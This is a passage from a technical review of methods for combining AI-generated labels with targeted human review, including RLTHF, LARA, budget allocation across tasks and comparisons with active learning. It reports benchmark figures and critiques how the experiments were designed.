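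Most of ACT's lead over the original form of confidence-driven inference came from the selection rule. Gligorić and colleagues designed that older method for statistical estimates rather than training labels. On CIFAR10 with the proportional rule, using scores from the older method's trained error classifier gave 72.22%, while using the GPT-4o critic's scores gave 64.70%. Switching the classifier's scores to thresholding raised its result to 84.91%, and replacing them with the critic's scores then added only 3 points. On VQA-RAD with thresholding, the classifier's scores gave 67.44% and the critic's 67.02%.

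The comparison is also a little unfair to the older method, because Lin and colleagues ran it with the proportional rule instead of its own square-root rule, which would have kept the weights much smaller.

### Which missed errors do harm

After thresholding, the irony dataset had about twice Fashion-MNIST's share of wrong labels, but the gap between its student model and one trained on human labels was only half as large. The irony results are noisy, but the kind of labelling error probably matters as well as the number of errors.

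Suppose an annotator mislabels 100 of 1,000 deer photographs. If the errors are scattered, most photographs of deer in each pose and background are still labelled "deer", and a student that learns the most common label for each kind of image will be right. If the 100 errors are instead all the photographs of deer in snow, labelled "horse", the data contain no correctly labelled examples of deer in snow, and the student learns to label them as horses.

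More data makes up for label errors only when they are random. If yes-or-no labels are flipped at random at a rate η, each noisy label is worth roughly (1 − 2η)² clean ones, or 0.36 at an error rate of 20%, and a model trained on enough of them will still learn the right answer. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove for one family of models that a student trained to copy a biased teacher can keep a fixed error however much data it trains on. In the same setting, they remove this error by training the teacher to predict the student's remaining mistakes on correctly labelled data. They also point out that copying an accurate teacher can beat training on the original labels, because the teacher smooths out noise in them.

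Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of scattered and consistent label errors. Their student model reads a short message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a ticket. They trained it on 2,818 examples written by a language model, after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. For scattered errors, they replaced the right label with another option at random, and for consistent errors, they always used the option that students trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one.

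| Wrong training labels | Test accuracy | Clean examples that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 10%, scattered | 86.7% | not given |
| 20%, scattered | 83.5% | about 1,100 |
| 40%, scattered | 78.1% | not given |
| 20%, consistent | 79.4% | about 455 |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, consistent errors lowered accuracy more than twice as much as scattered ones. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options from mistakes on the test items, which may exaggerate the harm. Scattered errors did more damage when there were fewer examples. At a 20% error rate, they lowered accuracy by 5.6 points with half the data and 3.4 points with all of it. They also made the student underconfident. Its average confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy with 20% scattered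 errors, compared with 6.6 points above with clean labels.

Real annotators' errors tend to be consistent. *MIND* (2026) describes label noise from models as a systematic bias that depends on the item, unlike classical random error. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that a language model's errors pushed items towards certain classes, and that student models learning from graph data (items joined by links) had particular trouble with these errors. When Khan and Misri had a second model relabel their test items, it chose the confusable option in 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

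Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared real model errors with random ones on medical images. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical pictures and captions, supplied the machine labels. To create the random errors, they corrupted correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. The table shows the students' area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) when training also included 1,000 human labels.

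| Dataset | Error rate | BiomedCLIP's errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (tumour tissue) | 27.2% | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 20.5% | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 28.3% | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The model's errors were much worse than random ones on the first two datasets. On skin lesions, part of the gap comes from coarse labels, since BiomedCLIP only separated benign from malignant while the task had eight types. On chest X-rays, random errors were worse because most findings there are rare. If 2% of X-rays show a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random gives about 28 false positives and 1.4 true positives per 100 X-rays. BiomedCLIP's "abnormal" label was crude, but X-rays with a finding were still more likely to receive it.

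### When to leave the machine labels out

A student model can do better without an AI labeller's labels if the labeller's errors are consistent enough. Xu and colleagues trained student models on PatchCamelyon with and without 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP, whose own area under the ROC curve was about 0.84.

| Human labels | Human labels only | With 50,000 machine labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
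| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

The machine labels keep the student's performance near BiomedCLIP's own, which helps a lot when there are 10 human labels and hurts a lot when there are 5,000. Using a bigger student doesn't remove this limit. Across six networks of 8 to 89 million parameters, the students that relied mainly on machine labels all scored between 0.841 and 0.865. On the skin lesions, losses designed to tolerate wrong labels reduced the damage but did not change the point at which machine labels began to hurt.

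Xu and colleagues propose adding the machine labels only if a student trained on the human labels alone scores below the annotator on human-labelled validation data. This test gave the right answer in 39 of 42 cases, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically significant. Lin and colleagues tried no λ below 0.6, so they never tested dropping the machine labels. The test can give the wrong answer under thresholding, where the reviewed items are the ones the critic flagged. A student trained on those items alone may score below the annotator because they are unusual, even if a student trained on the same number of randomly chosen human labels would have scored above it.

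## Spending the budget in rounds

Lin and colleagues choose the whole review list before anyone has checked a label. A team can instead split the budget into batches and use each batch's results to choose the next.

Suppose a critic gives the same high error score to 1,000 photographs and 1,000 drawings, and people can review only 1,000 of the labels. 60% of the photographs have wrong labels, but only 10% of the drawings do. If people choose all 1,000 at random, they review about 500 of each and find 350 errors on average. If they instead start with 100 of each, they find about 60 errors among the photographs and 10 among the drawings. If they then use the other 800 reviews on photographs, they find about 550 errors in total.

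The human labels from a batch can also retrain the critic. *OPV* (2025) describes a model that looks for mistakes in long written solutions. In each round, the model judges every sampled solution several times. Experts then mark the mistakes in the solutions where its judgements are least certain, and the model trains on their labels.

Early batches also expose problems in the instructions. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an attempt to relabel ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, using trained annotators and guidelines based on earlier studies of its problems. The annotators kept finding new edge cases, so the team changed class names and definitions partway through and had to send annotators back to images they had already labelled. A small first batch would probably have revealed some of these cases sooner.

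### What rounds cost

Each round adds a delay, because someone has to collect the labels, update the scores and draw up a new list. How long this takes depends mainly on what gets updated. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025), a language model took about two days to label a collection of documents, or five to six days for the largest collection. Retraining the model after each batch would mean relabelling the collection while the reviewers waited. Updating a simple calibration curve instead took 1 to 10 seconds in total.

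Small batches are also noisy. Suppose 30% of the photographs and 20% of the drawings have wrong labels, and people review ten of each. The drawings will show more errors than the photographs about 22% of the time, and the two will tie another 18% of the time. A team that uses this evidence to decide where to spend the rest of its budget will often choose the wrong group.

More rounds don't help reviewers find errors they are never shown. In the earlier example, reviewers saw only comments marked as hateful, so they found none of the hateful comments that had been left unmarked. A second batch chosen the same way would also leave those comments out. Setting aside part of each batch for a random audit would expose the problem. Correcting an estimated rate also requires recording each item's chance of review in every batch.

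### RLTHF, step by step

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels to train language models to give answers that people like, often with the help of a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the reward model as the critic. (The name stands for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback".)

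For each pair, they calculate a margin:

Δ = score of the answer labelled better − score of the other answer

The reward model's probability that the label is right is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the margin. A margin of 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. The procedure has six steps.

1. A language model such as GPT-4o reads a description of the task and labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
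3. A program sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest. The curve falls steeply, flattens out and then falls steeply again. The end of the first steep part is called the elbow, and the start of the second is called the knee. Labels before the elbow are mostly right, while errors are concentrated after the knee.
4. The program finds the "reflection point", where the margin is the negative of the margin at the elbow. If the elbow is at 3, the reflection point is at −3. The program flips every label with a lower margin, and people start reviewing at the reflection point.
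5. The next training set combines the human-labelled pairs with machine-labelled pairs from the top of the curve, stopping well short of the knee. Each human-labelled pair appears four times.
6. A new reward model trains on this set and scores all the pairs, including those left out of its training, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

In the first round, the reward model has been trained only on the annotator's labels, so a low margin means that a label doesn't fit the pattern of the others. People also check a few pairs from the top of the curve, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure that the annotator is doing the task roughly as intended.

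Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and then used the last reward model to label the rest. Concentrating the reviews in a quarter or a half of the data worked better than spreading the same number over all of it, but an eighth was too little.

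On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%, or about 6,500 pairs. Reward models trained on the relabelled full datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR. The rounds took place within a quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 24% of the pairs in that quarter for HH-RLHF and 28% for TL;DR.

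They then trained a small language model on each set of preference labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before this training. The random baseline used as many human labels as RLTHF.

| Preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
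| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results support the claim that RLTHF can match full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. They are weaker evidence that it outperforms full human labelling, because its leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points are about as large as the margin of error with 4,000 test prompts.

The test also lacks an important baseline, a reward model trained only on the 6–7% of labels that came from humans. As the comparisons on medical images showed, a few thousand human labels can beat a mixture dominated by machine labels. The random baseline doesn't show whether that would happen here, because it kept all the other GPT-4o labels and gave the human labels no extra weight.

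That weighting made a large difference. Xu and colleagues ran five rounds with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, adding human labels for 4% of the working quarter in each round.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no removal of doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
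| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Correcting labels alone achieved almost nothing. Repeating each human label four times has the same effect as giving machine labels a weight of 0.25, far below the 0.6 at which Lin and colleagues stopped. Repeating each human label eight times was too much, especially in later rounds, so Xu and colleagues advise starting with many repeats and reducing them as human labels accumulate.

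Collecting the human labels in rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting them all at once. But smaller batches brought no clear further benefit in a comparison of 4% with 8% of the quarter per round. The paper recommends about two batches, which would avoid most of the delay.

### Flipping labels without review

RLTHF reduces the number of human reviews by flipping the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. This is possible because a preference label has only two values, whereas a critic that rejects one of ten classes still leaves nine possible labels.

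If a share p of the labels in a group is wrong, flipping all of them corrects p and spoils 1 − p, for a net gain of 2p − 1. Flipping therefore adds errors when p is below 50%. With 100 labels and p = 80%, flipping corrects 80 and spoils 20, leaving 60 fewer errors. Reviewing all 100 would leave 80 fewer errors but use 100 reviews.

Xu and colleagues assume that p is high beyond the reflection point, because a label there conflicts with strong patterns in the rest of the data. This is reasonable for occasional mistakes, but not when the pattern itself is wrong. If an annotator usually favours the longer answer, even when it is padded, the reward model learns that longer is better. In the few pairs where the annotator rightly chose a short answer, the margin is strongly negative, and the program flips a correct label. Later human labels can weaken the pattern, but only if they include enough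 pairs where the shorter answer is better.

None of their experiments removes only flipping. In the five rounds without human labels, which used only the automatic steps, accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed between 73.5% and 75.7%. Flipping did little by itself, but it may still help once human labels have improved the reward model.

The reference labels make the assumption look safer than it is. Both datasets contain many doubtful human preferences, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment, and also as the answers from simulated human review. The test therefore favours the procedure it is meant to examine, because its ground truth already assumes that labels contradicted by a reward model are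 wrong.

A language model trained on the altered labels had a win rate of 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% on TL;DR, compared with 51.0% and 59.4% for one trained on the original labels. This suggests that the flips corrected more errors than they introduced, at least as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results don't show how RLTHF would perform with real reviewers, whose answers would sometimes contradict the reward model.

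*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) deals with the same problem in graph data, where a network model learns from a language model's labels and then revises them. The labels usually settle within two to four rounds, with 83–98% of the changes made in the first. This doesn't show that the final labels are accurate, since a revision can introduce an error as well as correct one. To limit such errors, the method accounts for how reliable the labels are in each part of the graph before changing one.

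A team can test flipping with a small number of human checks. If people check 50 randomly chosen labels beyond the reflection point and find 45 wrong, the estimated error rate there is 90%, give or take about 8 points, which is high enough to make flipping worthwhile.

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) collect human feedback on answers where the reward model strongly conflicts with the language model being trained, and use it to improve both models. They report better results on two tasks, even when the reward model starts out biased.

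### Recalibrating while people review: LARA

Researchers compare search engines using test collections, which consist of queries, documents, and human judgements of whether each document is relevant to a query. Takehi and colleagues developed LARA (LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments) to build these collections with fewer human judgements.

In LARA, a language model first gives each document a probability for every level of relevance. People start by labelling the documents with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely levels. After each human judgement, a logistic regression re-estimates how the model's probabilities relate to human labels. LARA then recalculates the margins with the adjusted probabilities and picks the next document. When the budget runs out, each remaining document gets the level with the highest adjusted probability.

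Suppose the model marks too many documents as relevant, and reviewers find that only 15% of those it scored at 0.5 are relevant. LARA might then estimate that documents have an even chance of being relevant at a score near 0.9. Reviewers next check documents scored around 0.9, and LARA changes the label of an unreviewed document scored at 0.6 from relevant to irrelevant. This too is automatic flipping, but it is based on human judgements of documents with similar scores. The correction is least reliable in score ranges that people have not reviewed, because there it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

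Takehi and colleagues offer a theorem that reviewing the label with the smallest true margin gives the greatest potential reduction in errors. With two levels of relevance, this is the same as reviewing the label most likely to be wrong, but with three levels the two choices can differ. A document whose three levels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 has a margin of 0.05 and a 50% chance of a wrong label. A document with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a margin of 0.10 but a 60% chance of a wrong label. LARA reviews the first document before the second, although reviewing the second would remove more errors on average.

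LARA was tested on four collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), with Llama-3.1-70B as the annotator. Each method's judgements were used to rank the search engines that had taken part, and that ranking was compared with the one from the complete human judgements. The table gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, for the case where people judged one document in 64. The last column shows the version of LARA that divides the budget equally among the queries.

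| Collection | Human judgements | Humans only, best method | Model only | Random review | Review by raw probabilities | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-7 | 1,255 | 0.751 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.903 |
| TREC-8 | 1,357 | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.882 |
| Robust04 | 4,866 | 0.857 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| TREC-COVID | 939 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.953 |

On TREC-8, LARA reduced the share of search-engine pairs in the wrong order from about 10% with raw probabilities to 6%. On Robust04 and TREC-COVID, the model's own labels already gave nearly the right ranking, so LARA had little to improve. Individual engines could still be far out of position. On TREC-8, the largest such error among the 131 engines was 99 places with the model's labels alone, 50 with LARA at this budget, and 20 with LARA when people judged one document in 16.

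The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the human judgements. On TREC-8, a different prompt raised the model-only score from 0.788 to 0.871, close to LARA's score with 1,357 human judgements. On TREC-7, the same prompt lowered the score from 0.861 to 0.846, so a team without human labels wouldn't know which prompt to use.

These results support calibration well, but the case for rounds is less certain, because the method that used raw probabilities to choose labels for review also left the unreviewed labels uncalibrated. Takehi and colleagues did not test a single selection followed by one calibration at the end, which might have captured much of the gain. But updating LARA takes seconds, so there is little reason not to do it.

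Dividing the budget also makes LARA practical for several reviewers. Each can finish one set of queries before the next reviewer starts, so they don't all have to be available at once. Dividing the budget worked about as well as choosing from all the documents together, and slightly better when each query had its own share of it.

### Sharing reviews among tasks

A budget may have to cover many tasks, such as 68 survey questions or a dozen kinds of customer complaint. If the goal is an accurate average for each, the tasks where AI predictions track human answers poorly need more human labels, but nobody knows in advance which tasks those are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a policy that identifies them as the labels arrive.

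They estimate each average using the correction for mixed labels described earlier. Its variance is A/n, where n is the number of human labels for the task and A is the variance that remains after making the best use of the AI predictions. If w is the importance of the task and c the price of a label, one more label reduces the weighted variance per dollar by about

w × A / (c × n²)

Suppose two equally important tasks have A values of 4 and 1, and each has ten labels. The next label is worth 0.04 on the harder task and 0.01 on the easier one. If each new label goes to the task where it is worth more, the harder task ends up with twice as many labels, in line with the square-root rule.

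A has to be estimated from the same few labels, so the estimate can be wrong. Suppose 30% of people would answer yes to a question. About 37% of the time, the first three answers will all be the same, and the estimated variance will be zero. A policy that relied on this estimate would never collect more labels for the question.

Ye and colleagues therefore add a bonus to each estimate of A, and the bonus shrinks as the task gets more labels. This is called an upper confidence bound, because it treats each task as being as hard as the evidence reasonably allows. In their survey test, a question with three identical answers starts with a bonus of about 0.21, close to the highest true A of any question (0.239), so it soon gets more labels.

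They prove that the gap in variance between their policy and the ideal allocation shrinks almost as fast as 1/B², where B is the budget. The total variance shrinks only as 1/B, so with enough labels the extra variance from having to learn the allocation becomes negligible. The proof covers a version of the policy with a more cautious bonus than the one in their experiments.

The headline savings come from two different tests:

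- **Simulated data:** With 100 artificial questions of widely varying difficulty, the policy needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human labels than equal shares for the same error.
- **Survey data:** The test used 68 multiple-choice questions from Twin-2K-500, a survey for which GPT-4.1-mini predicted each respondent's answers. Here the saving was 2.5% to 4.5%, and only from 2,000 labels onwards.

Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal shares gave lower errors on the survey. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to the 25 yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to one of these happened to lean strongly to one side, its estimated variance fell, and the policy shifted labels to other questions while the average was still wrong. The bonus reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

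The policy had less to gain on the survey than on the simulated data in any case. With equal weights and prices, splitting the budget equally across Q tasks gives a total variance of QΣA/B, while the best split gives (Σ√A)²/B. The equal split's variance is higher by a fraction equal to the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of √A. This fraction was about 10% on the survey and 36% on the simulated data. Even perfect knowledge of A could therefore have saved only about 9% of the labels on the survey and 27% in the simulation.

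How the budget is divided can matter more when importance or price varies. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed from the survey, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than with equal shares when weights, prices and difficulty varied together. They updated the policy after every label in their experiments. The same calculation can run between batches, but they leave studying batched collection to future work.

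### Handing over before the label is finished

Many AI annotators now write out their reasoning before they give a label. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a method that uses this reasoning to decide during labelling whether an item should go to a person. The items are AI-generated images, and the labels cover properties such as whether a picture matches its prompt.

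After each step of the AI's reasoning, a router (a model that decides whether the AI or a person handles an item) estimates how likely the AI's label is to differ from a human one. It hands the item to a person at the earliest point where human review seems necessary, and a scoring model keeps the number of handovers within the budget. For example, if the prompt asks for three red cups and the AI's count starts to change between steps, a person could take over before it reaches an answer. Handing over too early wastes human effort on items the AI would have labelled correctly, and waiting too long uses computation unnecessarily. The paper reports higher accuracy than several other methods at the same human budget.

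*The Differential Reasoning Router* describes a router that chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model before any reasoning begins. It predicts from the query alone how likely each model is to be right, and uses the reasoning model only if the expected gain justifies the extra cost. If the predictions are 85% for the quick model and 82% for the reasoning model, using the reasoning model would cost more and make the label less likely to be right. A router that reads the reasoning before choosing has more evidence, but some reasoning must be generated first, which adds to the cost.

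Stopping early saves little money at Lin and colleagues' prices. Halting the AI annotator halfway on the 5,000 images that go to people would save $5, while reviewing those images would cost $400. The saving would be larger if the annotator reasoned at length, but most of the benefit would still have to come from choosing better items for review.

Deciding item by item also makes the budget harder to control because routing, unlike thresholding, handles each item before the later ones have been assessed for doubt. If the cut-off is too low, the reviews run out before the last items arrive, and if it is too high, some reviews go unused. Processing the items in batches would let a team adjust the cut-off along the way, provided the batches are in random order.

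## Comparison with plain active learning

Plain active learning also collects human labels in rounds, but it uses each one on the item that should teach the student model most. Critic-guided review uses each one to check the existing label most likely to be wrong. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) describes active learning as looking ahead to unlabelled data and cleaning as looking back at labels already collected.

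Suppose an AI annotator has labelled a set of animal photographs, and a student model is learning from them. The table shows where each method would direct human effort.

| Student's prediction | Machine label | Example | Active learning | Critic-guided review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Suspect | A blurred fox labelled "dog" | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertain | Sound | A blurred deer labelled "deer" | Yes | No |
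| Certain | Suspect | A sharp photograph of a cat labelled "dog" | No | Yes |
| Certain | Sound | A sharp photograph of a horse labelled "horse" | No | No |

Plain active learning selects the examples the student model is uncertain about, while a critic selects those whose AI labels look wrong. Which works better depends on whether the AI labels are in use. Suppose an AI has labelled 1,000 photographs, 100 of them wrongly, and the student is uncertain about 200, including 50 of the mislabelled ones. With 100 reviews, people guided by a perfect critic would correct all 100 errors. If they instead reviewed 100 of the 200 uncertain photographs, they would correct about 25 errors and confirm about 75 labels that were already right. In plain active learning those 75 labels would be useful, because the photographs would have had no labels before.

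A single model can supply both kinds of score. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, train a classifier on imperfectly labelled images, then rank the images for relabelling by

score = −log p(label) − H

where p(label) is the probability that the classifier gives to the existing label, and H is the entropy of its prediction. Uncertainty sampling would rank images by H alone, highest first. Bernhardt and colleagues subtract H because ambiguous images may need several expert opinions before a majority forms.

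With two classes, a sharp photograph of a cat labelled "dog" might have a p(label) of 0.02, which gives a score of 3.91 − 0.10 = 3.81. A blurred photograph with a 50–50 prediction scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and a sharp, correctly labelled photograph with a p(label) of 0.98 scores −0.08. This score ranks the mislabelled cat first, while uncertainty sampling ranks the blurred photograph first.

The score fails if the classifier has memorised the wrong label, because p(label) is then close to 1. Chen and colleagues, who rank labels by the student's loss, reduce this risk by stopping training early. Models tend to fit the correct labels first, so a label that still has a high loss when training stops is more likely to be wrong.

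### ACT against active learning

Lin and colleagues compared ACT with pseudo-labelling and an active version of pseudo-labelling on CIFAR10. Each method used human labels for 5,760 images, or 11.52% of the total. In pseudo-labelling, the student trains on human labels for randomly chosen images, labels other images, and adds its confident predictions (for example, those above 0.9) to the training set. The active version starts with 100 human labels per class and uses the other 4,760 for images where the student's prediction has the highest entropy. The table shows these results beside others from the same paper.

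| Training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human labels for every image | 88.66% |
| ACT, thresholding with λ tuned | 87.95% |
| ACT, plain cross-entropy | 85.59% |
| Active pseudo-labelling | 85.39% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 83.67% |
| GPT-4o labels only | 81.55% |

ACT beat active pseudo-labelling by 2.56 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show that the critic was responsible. ACT also had GPT-4o's mostly correct labels for the 44,240 images that nobody reviewed. The other two methods relied on the predictions of ResNet18, a far smaller model, for any image without a human label.

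The loss also differed. Lin and colleagues tuned a weight, λ, that let human labels count for more than machine labels in ACT, but they trained the other students with plain cross-entropy. When ACT uses plain cross-entropy too, its lead shrinks to 0.2 points, less than the spread between runs. Extra weight on human labels might also have helped active pseudo-labelling.

A fair test of the critic would train three students with GPT-4o's labels for all 50,000 images, the same loss and the same budget of 5,760 human reviews. They would differ only in whether the images for review were chosen by the critic's scores, by the student's uncertainty or at random. A fourth student, trained by active learning without GPT-4o's labels, would show how much those labels contribute. CIFAR10 already has a human label for every image, so the test would need only more computation. With five runs per method,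 it could detect differences of roughly one point.

Bernhardt and colleagues came closest to running this test, although their initial labels did not come from a language model. They took 5,000 images in which 30% of the labels were wrong, and relabelled about a third of them. The student's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.4% when they ranked images for relabelling by their own score, and to 68.3% when they used BALD, an active-learning measure of the model's uncertainty. It would have reached 73.6% if all the labels had been correct.

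The two formulas were therefore equally useful for training, at least when people could relabel a third of the data. The quality of the ranking model mattered more. When Bernhardt and colleagues ranked the images with a model that had first learned from unlabelled images, the same student reached 70.9%. In a separate simulation of label accuracy, random selection needed 2.5 to 3 times as many new annotations as their ranking to get 90% of the labels right.

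### Human and AI labels on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared active learning with AI labelling of a whole dataset. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments on the official accounts of six political parties. A language model first filtered 277,902 comments down to 25,974 about immigration. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 then each labelled every one.

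Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the comments. Of these, 1,200 had labels from several people and were used for development and testing. The other 3,800 had one human label each and were available for training. Every active-learning run started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530.

The study compared seven conditions. In six of them, either people or an AI model labelled a random selection, an active selection or all 3,800 training comments. In the seventh, the AI labelled the whole pool. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments, and each figure is the mean over the four student models. For active learning, the table shows the results for selection by entropy.

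| Selection | Labels | Human | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 530 | 0.691 ($44) | 0.704 ($0.57) | 0.668 |
| Active | 530 | 0.707 ($44) | 0.706 ($0.57) | 0.673 |
| All training comments | 3,800 | 0.732 ($316) | 0.739 ($4.10) | 0.710 |
| Whole pool | 24,774 | – | 0.750 ($28) | 0.735 |

Qwen3.5 ran on the researchers' own processors, so it has no comparable price. The initial filtering cost another $6.14. The crowdworkers' labels cost 8.3 cents each, close to the price Lin and colleagues assumed.

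GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for less than the price of 530 human labels, and its labels produced better students for three of the four models. The exception was german-bert, which scored 0.718 with GPT-5.2's labels, 0.714 with 530 actively chosen human labels and 0.740 with all 3,800 human labels. When Hakimi and colleagues allowed for disagreement among the crowdworkers, the ranking of GPT-5.2's labels against the full human set did not change for any model.

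Part of GPT-5.2's advantage may come from the way people labelled the data. Each human training label was one person's judgement, while the test labels were majority votes, and the crowdworkers often disagreed. GPT-5.2's labels also left reviewers plenty to correct, as people confirmed only 61% of the comments it had marked as hostile. However, none of the seven conditions had people correct AI labels, so the study shows that cheap labels in bulk can beat active learning, but not what a critic and some human review would have added.

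Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no active-learning strategy reliably beat random selection. This is clearest for the AI labels, where selecting by entropy added only 0.002 to 0.005 on average. With human labels, though, entropy beat random selection on all four students by the last round, with an average gain of 0.016. Filtering may also have reduced what active learning could add, because it had already removed the irrelevant comments. Finding relevant items would matter more in an unfiltered pool.

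Prompt wording mattered more than the selection strategy. Hakimi and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-5.2. One asked a single question about hostility, and the other asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt improved macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050 over the single question, depending on the student. It stopped GPT-5.2 from treating almost any complaint that mentioned immigration as hostile. Among comments on welfare and economic competition, for example, the share GPT-5.2 marked as hostile fell from 62% to 34%, almost exactly the human rate.

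The labels also affected which kinds of error students made. Students trained on the 3,800 human labels produced about 2.1 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. The ratio was almost the same with GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, but rose to 3.2 with Qwen3.5's. Both models also marked a larger share of comments about border control as hostile than people did, by 49 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 55 for Qwen3.5.

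Students trained on AI labels were more confident when they were wrong than students trained on human labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Anyone who uses the student's uncertainty to choose which AI labels to review will therefore miss confident errors.

### More labels or better ones

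A team with a fixed sum of money can buy many cheap labels, a few reliable ones or a mixture. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this choice on yes-or-no language tasks. A small language model supplied cheap labels at a notional $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1 each. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, was trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

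In these experiments, the best split between cheap labels and correct ones depended on the budget. Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, because a handful of correct labels was not enough for a model to learn the task. A mixture worked best on a medium budget, and buying only correct labels worked best on a large one. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

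| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

The second column gives the best split without uncertainty sampling, measured by number of labels rather than money spent. With a budget of $257, a 90% share means about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, which divides the money almost evenly.

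Mallen and Belrose tested uncertainty sampling by training a model on cheap labels, then buying correct labels for the items it was least certain about. This raised accuracy by two points at $257, about as much as the variation between runs, and did not help at the other budgets. However, the method had a fair chance to help at only two of the five budgets, because at $17 and $65 there were no correct labels to allocate, and at $4,097 there was no training on cheap labels from which to measure the model's uncertainty. Putting two solved examples in the prompt helped more, raising accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%.

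Larger student models needed fewer correct labels. On a general-knowledge test, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. The correct labels covered different items from the cheap ones, so the results concern how to divide money between two kinds of label and don't measure the value of correcting a wrong label.

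In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from uncertainty sampling. They used step-by-step records of simulated household tasks, each with a deliberately introduced fault. The student, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had to identify the part of the system affected, who or what was responsible, and the cause. To reach a macro-F1 of 0.65, it needed 300 labels chosen by uncertainty or 400 chosen at random.

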